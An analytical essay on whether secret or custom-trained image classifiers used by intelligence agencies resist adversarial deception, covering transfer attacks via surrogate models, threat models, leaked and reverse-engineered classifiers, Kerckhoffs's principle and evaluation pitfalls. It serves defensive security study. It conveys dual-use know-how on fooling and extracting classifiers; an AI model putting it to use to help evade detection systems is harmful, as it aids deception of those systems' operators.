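# Whether secret or custom-trained analytic models raise the cost of deceiving them

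## Analytic models, rehearsed deception and the kinds of secrecy

An analytic model is a machine-learning model that sorts, labels, ranks or summarises collected material for intelligence analysts. There is usually far more of this material, such as satellite photographs, radio intercepts and captured documents, than people can examine. Anyone who wants to mislead an agency that uses such a model has to deceive both the model and the analysts. An adversary can practise first on similar models, which are free to download, but cannot practise on analysts in the same way. An agency can respond by keeping its own model secret, training it on private data or replacing it often. How much this helps is disputed, because security engineers have long distrusted defences that depend on the enemy not knowing how they work.

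Suppose an agency uses a classifier to flag mobile missile launchers in satellite images, and its analysts have time to examine little beyond what it flags. The adversary that owns the launchers has never had access to this classifier, but it has public image models, plenty of photographs of its own vehicles, and months to prepare. Its engineers test disguises on the public models and send the ones that fool them to the launcher crews.

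The agency's half of this scenario is old technology. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on fewer than 100 positive examples of such sites, and one network reached 98.2% average accuracy on the Chinese data. A missile site is a large fixed layout, so this result doesn't imply similar accuracy for a single truck under trees. The closest published match to the whole contest is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the US research institute RAND. It describes a scenario in which "Blue" hunts for a valuable "Red" asset with software that processes photographs, radar images and intercepted signals, while people review only the positive detections. Reviewers can therefore catch the mistake when the software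 flags a decoy, but not when it misses a launcher.

### What a classifier consists of

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, write such a model as a function *h*θ(*x*), where *x* is the input, such as the pixel values of one image, and θ is the model's weights, a long list of numbers that determine the output for any given *x*. The architecture is the form of the function, meaning how many layers of arithmetic it has and how they connect. Two classifiers with the same architecture can still often assign the same input to different categories because their weights differ.

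Training sets the model's weights, θ. The developers gather training data, here satellite images on which people have marked what is present, and an algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from those marks. The developers then freeze the weights and run the model on new images. It typically returns a probability for each category in its list, called the label set. An agency might use two labels, "launcher" and "no launcher", or forty that separate launcher types from fuel trucks and cranes. The model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on images that nobody has tampered with.

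Developers can make a custom model by fine-tuning an existing one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines fine-tuning as taking a model with general training and training it further on data from a particular task or field. A launcher classifier made this way may therefore be based on the same public image model that the adversary rehearses on.

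The model is also only one stage of a longer process. In the account of Papernot and colleagues, a sensor records something, preprocessing converts the recording into the form the model needs, the model produces an output, and a person or another system acts on it. For satellite images, preprocessing might mean cropping, rescaling and correcting for haze. (Strictly, software that also marks where in the picture the launcher stands is an object detector. Zhang and colleagues consider detectors the more realistic target, but most of the research on attacks concerns plain classifiers.)

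### Rehearsing a deception

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misreads it, though its true content is unchanged. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), the adversary turns an image *x*, whose true label is *y*, into an altered image *x*′, and succeeds if the target model *V* returns anything other than *y*. No pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε, so a person would still recognise a launcher in the altered image.

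The target model is the one the adversary wants to deceive, and a surrogate model is one the adversary holds and rehearses on instead. In a transfer attack, the adversary obtains or trains a surrogate, alters an image until the surrogate errs, and then presents that image to a target the adversary has never seen. This works surprisingly often, roughly because models trained for similar tasks make similar mistakes.

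The reported success of a transfer attack depends partly on the measure used. Suppose a target labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly, but only 20 of the same images after the adversary has altered them. Richards and colleagues would report the 60-point fall in accuracy. Another laboratory might report the remaining accuracy, 20%. A third might count only the 80 images that the target originally labeled correctly and report that 60 of them, or 75%, now deceive it. The transfer success rate is the share of inputs built on the surrogate that also deceive the target, and it means little unless one knows which images are in the denominator.

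Adversaries don't need gradients or optimisation for this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. A launcher crew with a public model, some netting and a camera could use similarly simple methods.

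However, secrecy can only protect against the part of a deception that depends on the model. A net thick enough to hide the launcher from a human analyst is ordinary camouflage, and it will beat a secret model as easily as a public one. Zhang and colleagues think the model-dependent part is smaller than the academic literature implies, and that there are often cheaper, more effective methods of concealment that don't exploit any weakness of AI.

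Their field test is the best reason to believe them. They designed printed patterns with complete knowledge of the three detection models involved, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patterns had cut detection to nearly zero in digital trials, but in the desert they stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them. The researchers estimated that Red would need patterns at least the size of football fields to work at realistic distances. Physical attacks are possible in principle. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that many adversarial images still misled a classifier after being photographed, though with a phone camera rather than a satellite. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) studied satellite images, including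 the possibility that a classifier sees the same place several times, but its experiments were purely digital. Success rates from digital experiments therefore overstate what the launcher's owner could achieve, because the owner can change the launcher's paint and netting but has no access to the pixels in the agency's images.

### What the adversary can learn from the target

An adversary with white-box access knows everything about the target model, including its weights, and can compute directly which alterations will cause an error. In the launcher case, getting that access would take a spy, a network intrusion or a careless contractor.

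Query access means the adversary can submit inputs and see the model's answers. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, grades this access by how much the model returns: only the top label, confidence scores for the top few labels, or scores for every label. Even the label alone is useful, because the adversary can adjust the disguise and try again.

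In the no-box setting, the adversary can neither inspect nor query the target model, and gets no feedback from it. The launcher's owner is normally in this position. The owner might learn something from an event such as a wartime strike on a disguised launcher, but the strike would hardly show which part of the disguise had failed. Richards and colleagues assume an even harsher situation, in which the adversary gets only one chance because a failed attempt alerts the defender.

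Published papers use these terms differently, which can mislead readers. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020), a no-box adversary cannot query the target, lacks its training set and has at most a few dozen example images. The adversary in *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) also cannot query the target, but its job is much easier because it knows what family of models the target belongs to and has data similar to the target's training data. "Black-box" is even more misleading, because some authors use it for an adversary with query access and others for one with no access at all.

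The launcher case is also of a kind that researchers have rarely studied. The launcher's owner has many photographs, but they only partly resemble the agency's training images. Suya and colleagues found no published attack designed for an adversary who has ample data of this kind but no query access, although they thought this was perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Most studies use surrogates whose training data closely match the target's, which favors the adversary.

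### What an agency can hide

"The model is secret" can mean at least eight different things.

1. That the agency uses a model at all. This is hard to conceal. In July 2026 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, publicly sought commercial AI for detecting changes across the globe, as Vance (2026), in *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*, reported. RAND's vignette simply assumes that Red knows.

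2. Which model it is. If the adversary learns the name of a commercial product and can buy a copy or an account, it moves from the no-box setting to query access without touching the agency's systems. Consolidation raises the stakes. The Pentagon's Maven system has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems, according to the AI chief quoted by Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, and a weakness in a widely shared model would reach everyone who relies on it.

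3. The weights. Owners usually guard these closely, unless they have released them on purpose.

4. The architecture. Richards and colleagues let their adversary know it exactly. They call the assumption pessimistic but reasonable, because so many developers build on the same few published designs.

5. The preprocessing. Zhang and colleagues tried an extreme version, shuffling the pixels of every image before classification. Attacks became much less effective however much Red knew about the model, but the classifier's own accuracy fell by 20 percent.

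6. The training data. Companies often describe the types of model they use and rarely share their labelled data, so Richards and colleagues expect an adversary to know less about the data than about the architecture. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, start from the opposite premise, that training data typically come from public sources. Both descriptions fit a fine-tuned launcher classifier: the general training used public pictures, and the last stage used the agency's own.

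7. The categories. An outsider may not know whether the label set has one entry for launchers or nine, or a separate one for decoys. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that grades pain from facial expressions. A patient hoping to fool it could collect suitable photographs but would probably not know which of many medical scales the labels follow.

8. Whether anyone has hardened the model, for example by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks across 181 models and found that attackers did better when their surrogate matched the target in this respect. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, unhardened surrogates took 49.2 percentage points more accuracy from unhardened targets, on average, than the best hardened surrogate did. Against hardened targets even the weakest hardened surrogate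 beat the unhardened ones, but only by 4.6 points. A wrong guess therefore costs the adversary far more when the target turns out to be unhardened.

In practice, a developer may keep some of these secrets but not others. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe how a commercial malware detector can combine a publicly known architecture with proprietary data, and known input features with undisclosed ones. They propose assessing separately what the adversary knows about the features, the algorithm and the training examples, as well as the adversary's leverage, meaning which features the adversary can change.

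### Secret models and custom-trained models

Secrecy and custom training are different properties, and an agency that confuses them may pay for the wrong thing. A commercial image model can have closely guarded weights but such ordinary training data that a dozen public models resemble it. The details of a custom-trained model can be public. Marcum and colleagues trained their networks for one specialised military purpose, then published the architecture, the approximate number of positive examples and the accuracy in a journal. Custom training may make a target model unlike the available surrogates. Secrecy keeps the adversary from finding out how much the target differs from them, or from building a better surrogate.

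An agency that wants a launcher classifier has three options. It can run a commercial model as sold, which the vendor and perhaps thousands of other customers can also access. It can use an adapted model, which is a commercial or open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that the agency or a contractor fine-tunes or configures for government use. The agency can then keep the final weights, the added data and the categories secret, though the original model may still be public. Or it can commission a bespoke model, trained from scratch by or for the government, largely on its own data. This option lets the agency keep the most secret, but it also costs the most, partly because the agency has to collect and label enough images of objects that their owners try to hide.

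Secrecy makes sense only if it lowers the adversary's chance of success by enough to justify what the defender gives up. The adversary may be able to recover some of its lost success with more surrogates and more effort. The defender may also lose accuracy: a custom-trained classifier that resists rehearsed disguises but has lower clean accuracy can miss undisguised launchers, even if the adversary never rehearses a deception.

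## Kerckhoffs's principle applied to trained models

The standard argument against secret models comes from military ciphers. In *La Cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs (1883) listed six requirements for a cipher that French army commanders could use for years. An enemy without the key must be unable to read the messages in practice, even if doing so is mathematically possible. The system must not need secrecy, so that it does no harm if the enemy gets hold of it. The correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. For convenience, the cipher must also suit the telegraph, be portable and operable by one person, and be easy to use.

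Kerckhoffs's principle, as people now understand it, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people who quote the principle often forget that the key must be replaceable. This requirement matters here because it isn't obvious what a trained model's key would be.

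Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He admitted that real codebreakers often don't, but he considered the assumption safe because it is pessimistic. He also thought it realistic in the long run, since the owner of any system must expect the enemy to discover it eventually. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned the idea into a rule for computers called open design. Under this rule, protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easy to guard, and never on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Experts can then review the mechanism without weakening it, skeptical users can check it for themselves, and nobody has to try to keep it secret after thousands of customers have received it.

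Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applied open design to trained models and concluded that hiding one brings little security. For the agency with the launcher classifier, the argument has four premises:

1. The secret will probably leak.
2. A leaked model is expensive to replace.
3. Secrecy shuts out the outside experts who would have found the model's flaws.
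4. A defence that has only faced attackers who were kept in the dark looks stronger than it is.

The usual conclusion is that the agency should plan as if the adversary already had the model. Even if all four premises are true, they don't justify the stronger conclusion, which people sometimes draw, that secrecy is worthless. The premises are also much truer of some models than of others.

### How secret models leak

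Kerckhoffs worried less about traitors than about how many people held the secret parts of a system, by which he meant physical things such as tables, codebooks and machines. If too many people held them, he argued, the army could lose the system in any engagement in which one of those people fought. He also knew that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard had stolen the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

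A trained model is more like a codebook than a key, because it takes a long time to produce and anyone who copies the file has all of it. According to Papernot, an insider could leak the model, or someone who owns a device that runs it could reverse-engineer the software.

Outsiders have reverse-engineered several models that companies shipped in their software. Google's Chrome browser contained a classifier that flagged phishing pages. Bin Liang and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), recovered about 85% of its scoring rules and then altered 100 real phishing pages so that every one got past it. In 2019 researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber took apart an antivirus product made by Cylance. They found that its model favoured a particular video game, and that adding text from the game to malicious files made the product pass most of them as safe. In August 2021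 a developer extracted NeuralHash from Apple's operating system. Apple planned to use this model to match users' photographs against known images of child abuse. Within about a day, other people had produced two different pictures that the model treated as the same.

All three models ran on machines that outsiders owned. The researchers needed only a copy of the product and some patience, and they could test their ideas on the real model as often as they liked. An adversary has no comparable access to a classifier that an agency runs on a closed network. Apple's plan illustrates the difference, since it included a second matching model that would run only on Apple's servers, and the people who extracted NeuralHash did not get that one. Saltzer and Schroeder's claim about leaks was also narrower than the slogan "no security through obscurity". They thought it unrealistic to keep a system secret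 once it was widely distributed.

The assumption that a model will leak is close to certain for a commercial model that the vendor ships to customers. It is also strong for a classifier that an agency installs on drones, because the adversary may shoot one down and recover the computer, which is Kerckhoffs's battlefield problem. It is weaker for a single model in a guarded data centre.

The model could still be stolen, because the launcher's owner is a state and states have spies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) describes 38 distinct ways of attacking the security of a model's weights. It recommends keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's reasoning. The report concerns the largest commercial models, whose size gives them some protection because a thief has to move an enormous file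 off the network unnoticed. An image classifier is much smaller, and one with 25 million weights, a common size, takes up about 100 megabytes and would fit on a memory stick.

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalled a former official of the US National Security Agency's computer security centre telling him that the standard assumption there was that the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. An agency that assumes this about its hardware has no obvious reason to be more optimistic about keeping a model file secret.

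Theft by copying is also hard to notice. Aitel (2004), a security professional, objected on a mailing list to an academic paper that treated computer security and physical security as essentially alike. He argued that you know if somebody stole your chair, but you may not know if somebody hacked you. The agency would still have its classifier, which would work normally on everything except the launchers that the adversary had used the copy to disguise.

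### Whether a model can work like a key

Kerckhoffs thought a military cipher should take longer than a few hours to break, because some messages stay sensitive for much longer and because an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. Some of his contemporaries had argued that three or four hours was enough, especially if the army could change keys, since wartime orders were sensitive for no longer than that. Kerckhoffs's second reason also applies to models. An adversary with the weights can check every new disguise against the real classifier before using it, until the agency replaces the model. The damage from a leak therefore depends on how quickly and how completely a replacement restores the secret.

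*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives two conditions for a legitimate secret in a machine-learning defence. The secret must be easy to replace, meaning that an efficient procedure can generate a new one if the old one leaks. It must also be impossible to extract, so that an adversary who queries the system learns nothing about it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an adversary can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

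A trained model is harder to replace than a cipher key. A computer can generate a new key in a fraction of a second, and the new key doesn't depend on the old one. Retraining a launcher classifier may take only hours of computing, but the agency would normally use the same labelled images, because it can't quickly find and label new examples of vehicles that somebody is hiding. It would then have to measure the new model's accuracy, and its analysts would have to learn which mistakes to expect. The agency would also have to know that the old model had leaked, and Aitel's remark suggests that it may not.

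Cipher keys are easy to replace, but Kerckhoffs still advised against relying on this. He called the freedom to change keys at will essential but deceptive, since an army could not count on doing so through the upheavals of a long campaign. Changing a classifier during a war will probably be harder for an agency than changing a key was for an army.

Whether a model meets the extraction condition depends on who can query it. Papernot explains that an adversary with query access can, in principle, extract a model by sending it chosen inputs, observing the predictions, and training a substitute that imitates them, so a model open to such queries fails the condition. In the no-box setting, the adversary can't observe predictions and so can't extract the model this way, but that protection comes from the network, not the model. Unlike a good cipher key, which stays hidden even from an enemy who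 intercepts every message, a model stays hidden only while the agency's access controls hold. A contractor's forgotten test account could be enough to give an adversary query access.

One cipher key also reveals nothing about another, a property that Carlini and colleagues don't list, probably because cryptographers take it for granted. An enemy that captures last month's key, or generates a million of its own to study, is no closer to finding this month's. Trained models are different because, as Papernot notes, they often share a large part of their errors.

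Shannon's theory shows why this is so damaging. He insisted that a secrecy system is a whole set of possible transformations, of which the user picks one. The enemy doesn't know which, and it is "only the existence of these other possibilities" that produces any secrecy. Treat the agency's model in the same way. Suppose the agency might have deployed any of *m* models, and the adversary thinks it deployed model *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if a particular disguise deceives model *i*, and 0 if it doesn't. The disguise then works with probability

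*P* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*s*ₘ.

For a cipher with 128-bit keys, a guessed key decrypts only the messages enciphered with that key, so the guess works with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸. Adding one more bit to the key halves the adversary's chance. Now suppose that there are 1,000 equally likely classifiers and that a certain pattern of netting deceives 600 of them. The netting works with probability 60%, even though the adversary has no idea which classifier the agency chose. If there were a million possible classifiers and the netting deceived the same share of them, the probability would still be 60%. The adversary's chance depends on the share of possible models that make the same mistake, not on the number of models.

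Shannon's framework also covers an adversary who doesn't know what type of model the agency uses. He suggested treating uncertainty about the type of cipher as part of the key, with a probability for each type. The launcher's owner can likewise assign a probability to each model architecture and look for a disguise that works against the likely ones.

A leaked model therefore remains somewhat useful to the adversary after the agency has retired it. If the agency trained the replacement on the same images, the old model is probably the best surrogate an outsider could get. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by building a separate, replaceable key into the model.

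Keeping the model secret can still help, because models share many of their mistakes but not all of them. If the netting would deceive every public model but only 30% of the models that the agency might plausibly have trained, hiding which one it chose removes most of the adversary's advantage. A cryptographer would consider a secret broken if the enemy could guess it 30% of the time, but an agency with no better option might reasonably consider it worth keeping.

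### What outside experts would have found

Kerckhoffs told of a Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war when the French war ministry received an enciphered dispatch while the head of its cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try to read it without the key, and he did so within a few hours. The ministry had trusted this cipher, and it learned how weak the cipher was only because the head of the office happened to be away.

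Governments later regularly asked outsiders to look for flaws in their ciphers. In 2000 two Belgian mathematicians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, won an open competition to design the cipher that would protect the US government's secrets. Gomes (2004) pointed out in *If You Want to Protect A Security Secret, Make Sure It's Public* that anybody could go online and examine it. The reasoning is that cryptographers all over the world will find more flaws than one organisation's staff. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in his newsletter, Crypto-Gram, in 1999 that no single company "outside the military" could afford to evaluate a new cipher.

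An intelligence agency may fall under that exception because, unlike an ordinary company, it may employ enough specialists to attack its own models properly. A custom classifier for one country's missile launchers would attract little outside help anyway, since hardly anyone except the agency and its adversaries has a reason to study it. By contrast, thousands of people had a reason to study the new government cipher, because banks and software companies were going to use it too.

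Security economists have questioned the scrutiny premise more generally. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) considers a large program with many small bugs. After *t* hours of testing and fixing, further bugs turn up at a rate of roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* is a constant. If hiding the source code makes each bug λ times harder to find, *t* hours of outside testing achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours with the code. Someone who had the code would then find the remaining bugs at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. Attackers without the code are λ times slower, so they find bugs at a rate of *K*/*t*, the same as in an open system. Openness therefore helps testers and attackers equally, and whether it is better on balance depends on factors that favor one side over the other.

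The argument for openness is weaker for an analytic model, for at least two reasons. First, the agency can give its own testers white-box access while denying it to the adversary, so secrecy slows only the adversary. Second, finding a flaw in a trained model does less to help its developer remove the remaining flaws. A programmer who learns of a bug can usually fix it, which leaves the attacker one fewer to find. A developer who learns that a certain pattern deceives a classifier can retrain on that pattern, but a great many others will remain. If a thousand outside researchers each published an adversarial example for the agency's model, the adversary might gain more from the collection than the agency did.

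*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) defends transparency but identifies two more differences between trained models and ordinary software. First, a model's behaviour depends so heavily on its training data that reviewers can't learn much from the untrained design alone. The agency could hardly publish that data, since a set of labelled launcher images would show the adversary which sites the satellites had found and how clearly they could see them. Second, people can game a metric more easily once they know it. Hall and colleagues see no good parallel in computer security for a system that becomes less useful simply because its owner has disclosed how it works.

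Still, developers who keep a model secret lose the help of outsiders in finding its faults. Many faults in a classifier are unrelated to deliberately altered images, and developers can correct them once someone points them out. The model may have learned to recognise the concrete pads on which the training launchers were parked. The labels may be wrong for one type of vehicle, or all the winter images may come from a single region. Developers overlook such faults in their own work. Customers of a secret model also have to take the vendor's word for its accuracy, which defeats one of the purposes of open design.

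As a cautionary example, Hall and colleagues describe how companies and governments believed for years that they could safely publish personal records once they had anonymised them by removing the names. They took the danger seriously only after researchers re-identified people in data that AOL and Netflix had released. Outsiders found the problem first, though experts inside those organisations could in principle have done so.

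*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) argued that organisations that face no market test, especially government agencies, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society. Secrecy that protects a classifier from adversaries also shields the officials who bought it from questions about whether it works.

The agency can compromise by giving the weights to a small team of cleared outsiders and paying them to break the model. It can also publish the architecture and training method while keeping the weights and images secret, roughly as Marcum and colleagues did with their missile-site detector. A few cleared reviewers can't replace a worldwide research community, and they may hesitate to embarrass the people who renew their contracts. But that community was never really available to test a model with few users and classified training data.

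### Tests against attackers who know too little

Even a well-staffed agency can fool itself if it tests a model only against the adversary it hopes to face. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, found an extreme example in the high-level guided denoiser, a defence that uses a neural network to clean each image before an ordinary classifier processes it. The defence had won a 2017 competition at a leading machine-learning conference, where it withstood more than 100 attackers who had no access to it.

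Uesato and colleagues first ran the kind of test that the denoiser's inventors had used. They built adversarial examples against the ordinary classifier, without the denoiser, and showed them to the defended system. No pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and the defended system labelled 75% of the images correctly. They then attacked the denoiser and classifier together as one network, with the same limit on pixel changes, and accuracy fell to 0%.

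Three other defences did almost as badly:

| Defence | Image collection | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which nudges images towards what a second model considers normal | CIFAR-10 | 75% | about 10% |
| Random padding and resizing | ImageNet | 36% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |

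ImageNet is a large public collection of photographs. The limit on pixel changes for CIFAR-10 was 8 steps instead of 2. A detector of adversarial images failed in the same way. It caught 99.7% of them when the attacker didn't know about the detector and none when the attacker did, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary images in both cases.

Uesato and colleagues give the gap a name and a formula. Let *L*(θ) be the model's average loss when each image receives the worst alteration within the limit, and let *L̂*(θ, *f*) be its average loss under the alterations that a particular attacker *f* manages to find. The model's obscurity to that attacker is

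Obscurity(θ, *f*) = *L*(θ) − *L̂*(θ, *f*).

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the denoiser's true loss was 100% and the transfer attack revealed 25%, so the obscurity was 75 percentage points. The denoiser appeared strong only because the attacker failed to find alterations that existed.

One of the defences they examined, training the model on adversarial examples, survived. The trained model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under direct attack. When Uesato and colleagues tried a different direct attack, accuracy was 51%, and the new attack succeeded where the old one had failed on only 0.2% of images. This accuracy is much less impressive on paper than 75%, but it doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance.

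Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. They consider a model's resistance to that attacker a bare minimum, and no evidence of how it will fare against later attacks. One of their reasons is that a white-box test also covers weaker adversaries, because a model that survives an attacker with full knowledge will also survive one with less, though the reverse isn't true.

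But the agency hopes its adversary doesn't know the model. If the launcher's owner can only rehearse on surrogates, the agency should expect a result closer to 75% than to 0%. On this reading, the competition result is decent evidence that secrecy helps, since the denoiser held up against more than 100 attackers. Carlini and colleagues say that the right evaluation depends on its purpose. Someone protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders who can't access it should test it differently from someone who wants to know the worst that could happen to a self-driving car.

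The 75% describes only one pairing of surrogate and target. Uesato and colleagues warn that a model with no real robustness can score anything from zero up to its clean accuracy under transfer attack, depending on how similar the surrogate is. An adversary who guessed that the agency was using a denoiser, and trained a surrogate that also used one, might do far better than the competitors did. The agency can't test the model against the adversary's actual surrogate, because it doesn't know what that is, but it can run the direct attack to learn how much of the model's performance depends on the secret.

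### What secrecy can still add

Saltzer and Schroeder noted in a footnote that not everyone accepted open design. People used to military security generally agreed that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of it, but some still wanted to keep the design secret. They argued that secrecy makes penetration harder and riskier, especially because the attacker is more likely to get caught. This view is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, which rules out relying on a secret design for security but leaves open whether secrecy can add to it.

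Modern defenders of openness mostly accept that secrecy can make a system harder to attack. Hall and colleagues agree that this may be true when the system is first built as well as possible, but they object to obscurity as the main protection because it makes people feel safer than they are. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, likewise accepts that classifying a program's code can increase an attacker's work, but warns that trying to keep a known flaw secret indefinitely is unlikely to succeed against determined opponents. This warning matters for users of trained models because adversarial examples are a flaw that is well known in the field and that nobody knows how to eliminate.

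Swire tries to use economics to work out when the extra layer is worth having. An owner who hides a system's defences has a kind of monopoly on information about them. Economists usually presume that competition and open information are better, so Swire looks for exceptions. He argues that secrecy works best when the attack is the first of its kind, when attackers learn little from attacking, and when they can't tell each other what they have learned. His example is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but the others will see him fall and walk around it. Secrecy protects software sold to the public least, because hackers can buy a copy, try one attack after another, and post the results.

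Secrecy protects a hidden camera much better than it protects the pit, since a trespasser can walk past the camera many times without discovering it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) reports that a later version of the model used a variable, *L*, for how much an attacker learns from each attack, and that Swire thought secrecy helped the defender a great deal in surveillance. In 2001, Swire applied this reasoning to Carnivore, a US government system for monitoring email. He concluded that better security alone probably couldn't justify opening it up, although there might be other reasons to.

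A classifier that searches satellite images is a surveillance system, and it does well on Swire's tests for whether secrecy helps, partly because a launcher's owner may never learn whether a disguise worked. The military setting also favours secrecy. According to the synopsis in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire's 2004 article found that disclosure tends to help attackers more than defenders when the defenders can reliably identify one another and have a chain of command that can improve defences. An agency can send a correction to everyone who uses its classifier without telling the public.

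However, Swire was thinking of attackers who learn by attacking. Surrogate models let an adversary learn without interacting with the target, by practising on other models, most of which have similar weaknesses. How well secrecy protects a classifier therefore depends on how closely the public models resemble the hidden one, which Swire had no reason to consider in 2001.

A deeper reason the principle can't settle the matter is that nobody has built an image classifier that stays secure without secrecy. Kerckhoffs told the army to give up secret methods because he believed it could have a cipher that was secure without them, and cryptographers eventually produced very good ones. No known model keeps its full accuracy against an adversary who has its weights, and the hardened model that Uesato and colleagues tested got fewer than half of the images right. An agency therefore has to combine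 several imperfect protections, such as hardening, secrecy, other sensors and analysts who check a sample of what the classifier rejected.

The principle is still useful for choosing among them. Suppose the agency can buy a model that gets 75% of disguised launchers right while it is secret and 0% once the adversary has the weights. These are the denoiser's figures, borrowed for illustration. Suppose it can also buy a hardened model that gets 60% right while secret and 45% after a leak, which are invented figures. If the probability that the adversary has the weights is *q*, the first model gets 75(1 − *q*)% right on average and the hardened one gets 60(1 − *q*) + 45*q*%. The two are equal when *q* is 25%. Below that the agency should prefer the model that depends on its secret, and above it the hardened one. (This assumes that the agency cares only about the average. If losing sight of every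 launcher at once would be a disaster, it should switch to the hardened model at a lower *q*.)

The agency will find it difficult to estimate *q*, because a successful theft may leave no trace and its own security staff are not the most neutral source. But it should keep the weights secret whichever model it buys. Secrecy is worth up to 75 percentage points for the first model and up to 15 even for the hardened one, which follows Kerckhoffs's principle about as closely as a classifier can.

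## Why deceptions built on public models work on unseen ones

Keeping a trained model secret protects poorly against deception because other models share many of its mistakes, and it isn't obvious why they do. If adversarial examples exploited accidents particular to one model's weights, they would rarely deceive a second model, and an agency that kept its weights secret would need little other protection. How much secrecy can help therefore depends on why models share mistakes.

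### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the data. Training leads a classifier to use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see. In satellite images of launchers, one pattern might be the shape of the chassis and another a faint texture from the paint. Both are real evidence of a launcher, but an adversary can reverse the texture with a change that nobody would notice.

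The paper defines the difference for a classifier with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* turns an image *x* into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

The texture is useful but not robust.

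To test whether such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues trained new models on pictures whose labels looked wrong. They slightly altered each picture in the training set until an ordinary classifier put it in a randomly chosen wrong category, then labelled it with that category. A picture of a dog, for example, might be altered until the classifier called it a cat, and then labelled "cat". The new models correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 95.3% for normally trained models and 10% for guessing.

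A little information from the visible features may have leaked into that version. In a harder version, every image in a category got the same wrong label, so anything a model learned from the visible dog would lower its test accuracy. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The tiny alterations evidently contained a lot of information about what real cats look like, which would be strange if they were quirks of one model's weights.

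Transfer follows fairly directly when two models learn from similar pictures, because they will pick up many of the same fragile patterns, and an adversary who reverses those patterns misleads both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on five architectures. The better an architecture learned from the mislabelled pictures, the more often adversarial examples built against the original classifier deceived ordinary models of that architecture. Five is a small sample, and the paper allows for other causes. It cites Preetum Nakkiran, who designed adversarial examples that don't transfer and found that they were useless for training a good classifier.

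Some adversarial examples depend on quirks of one model, and secret weights should stop those. Others exploit patterns in the data, and against them, training on different data would protect an agency better than secret weights. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) found that transfer between activity trackers fell sharply as their training data diverged.

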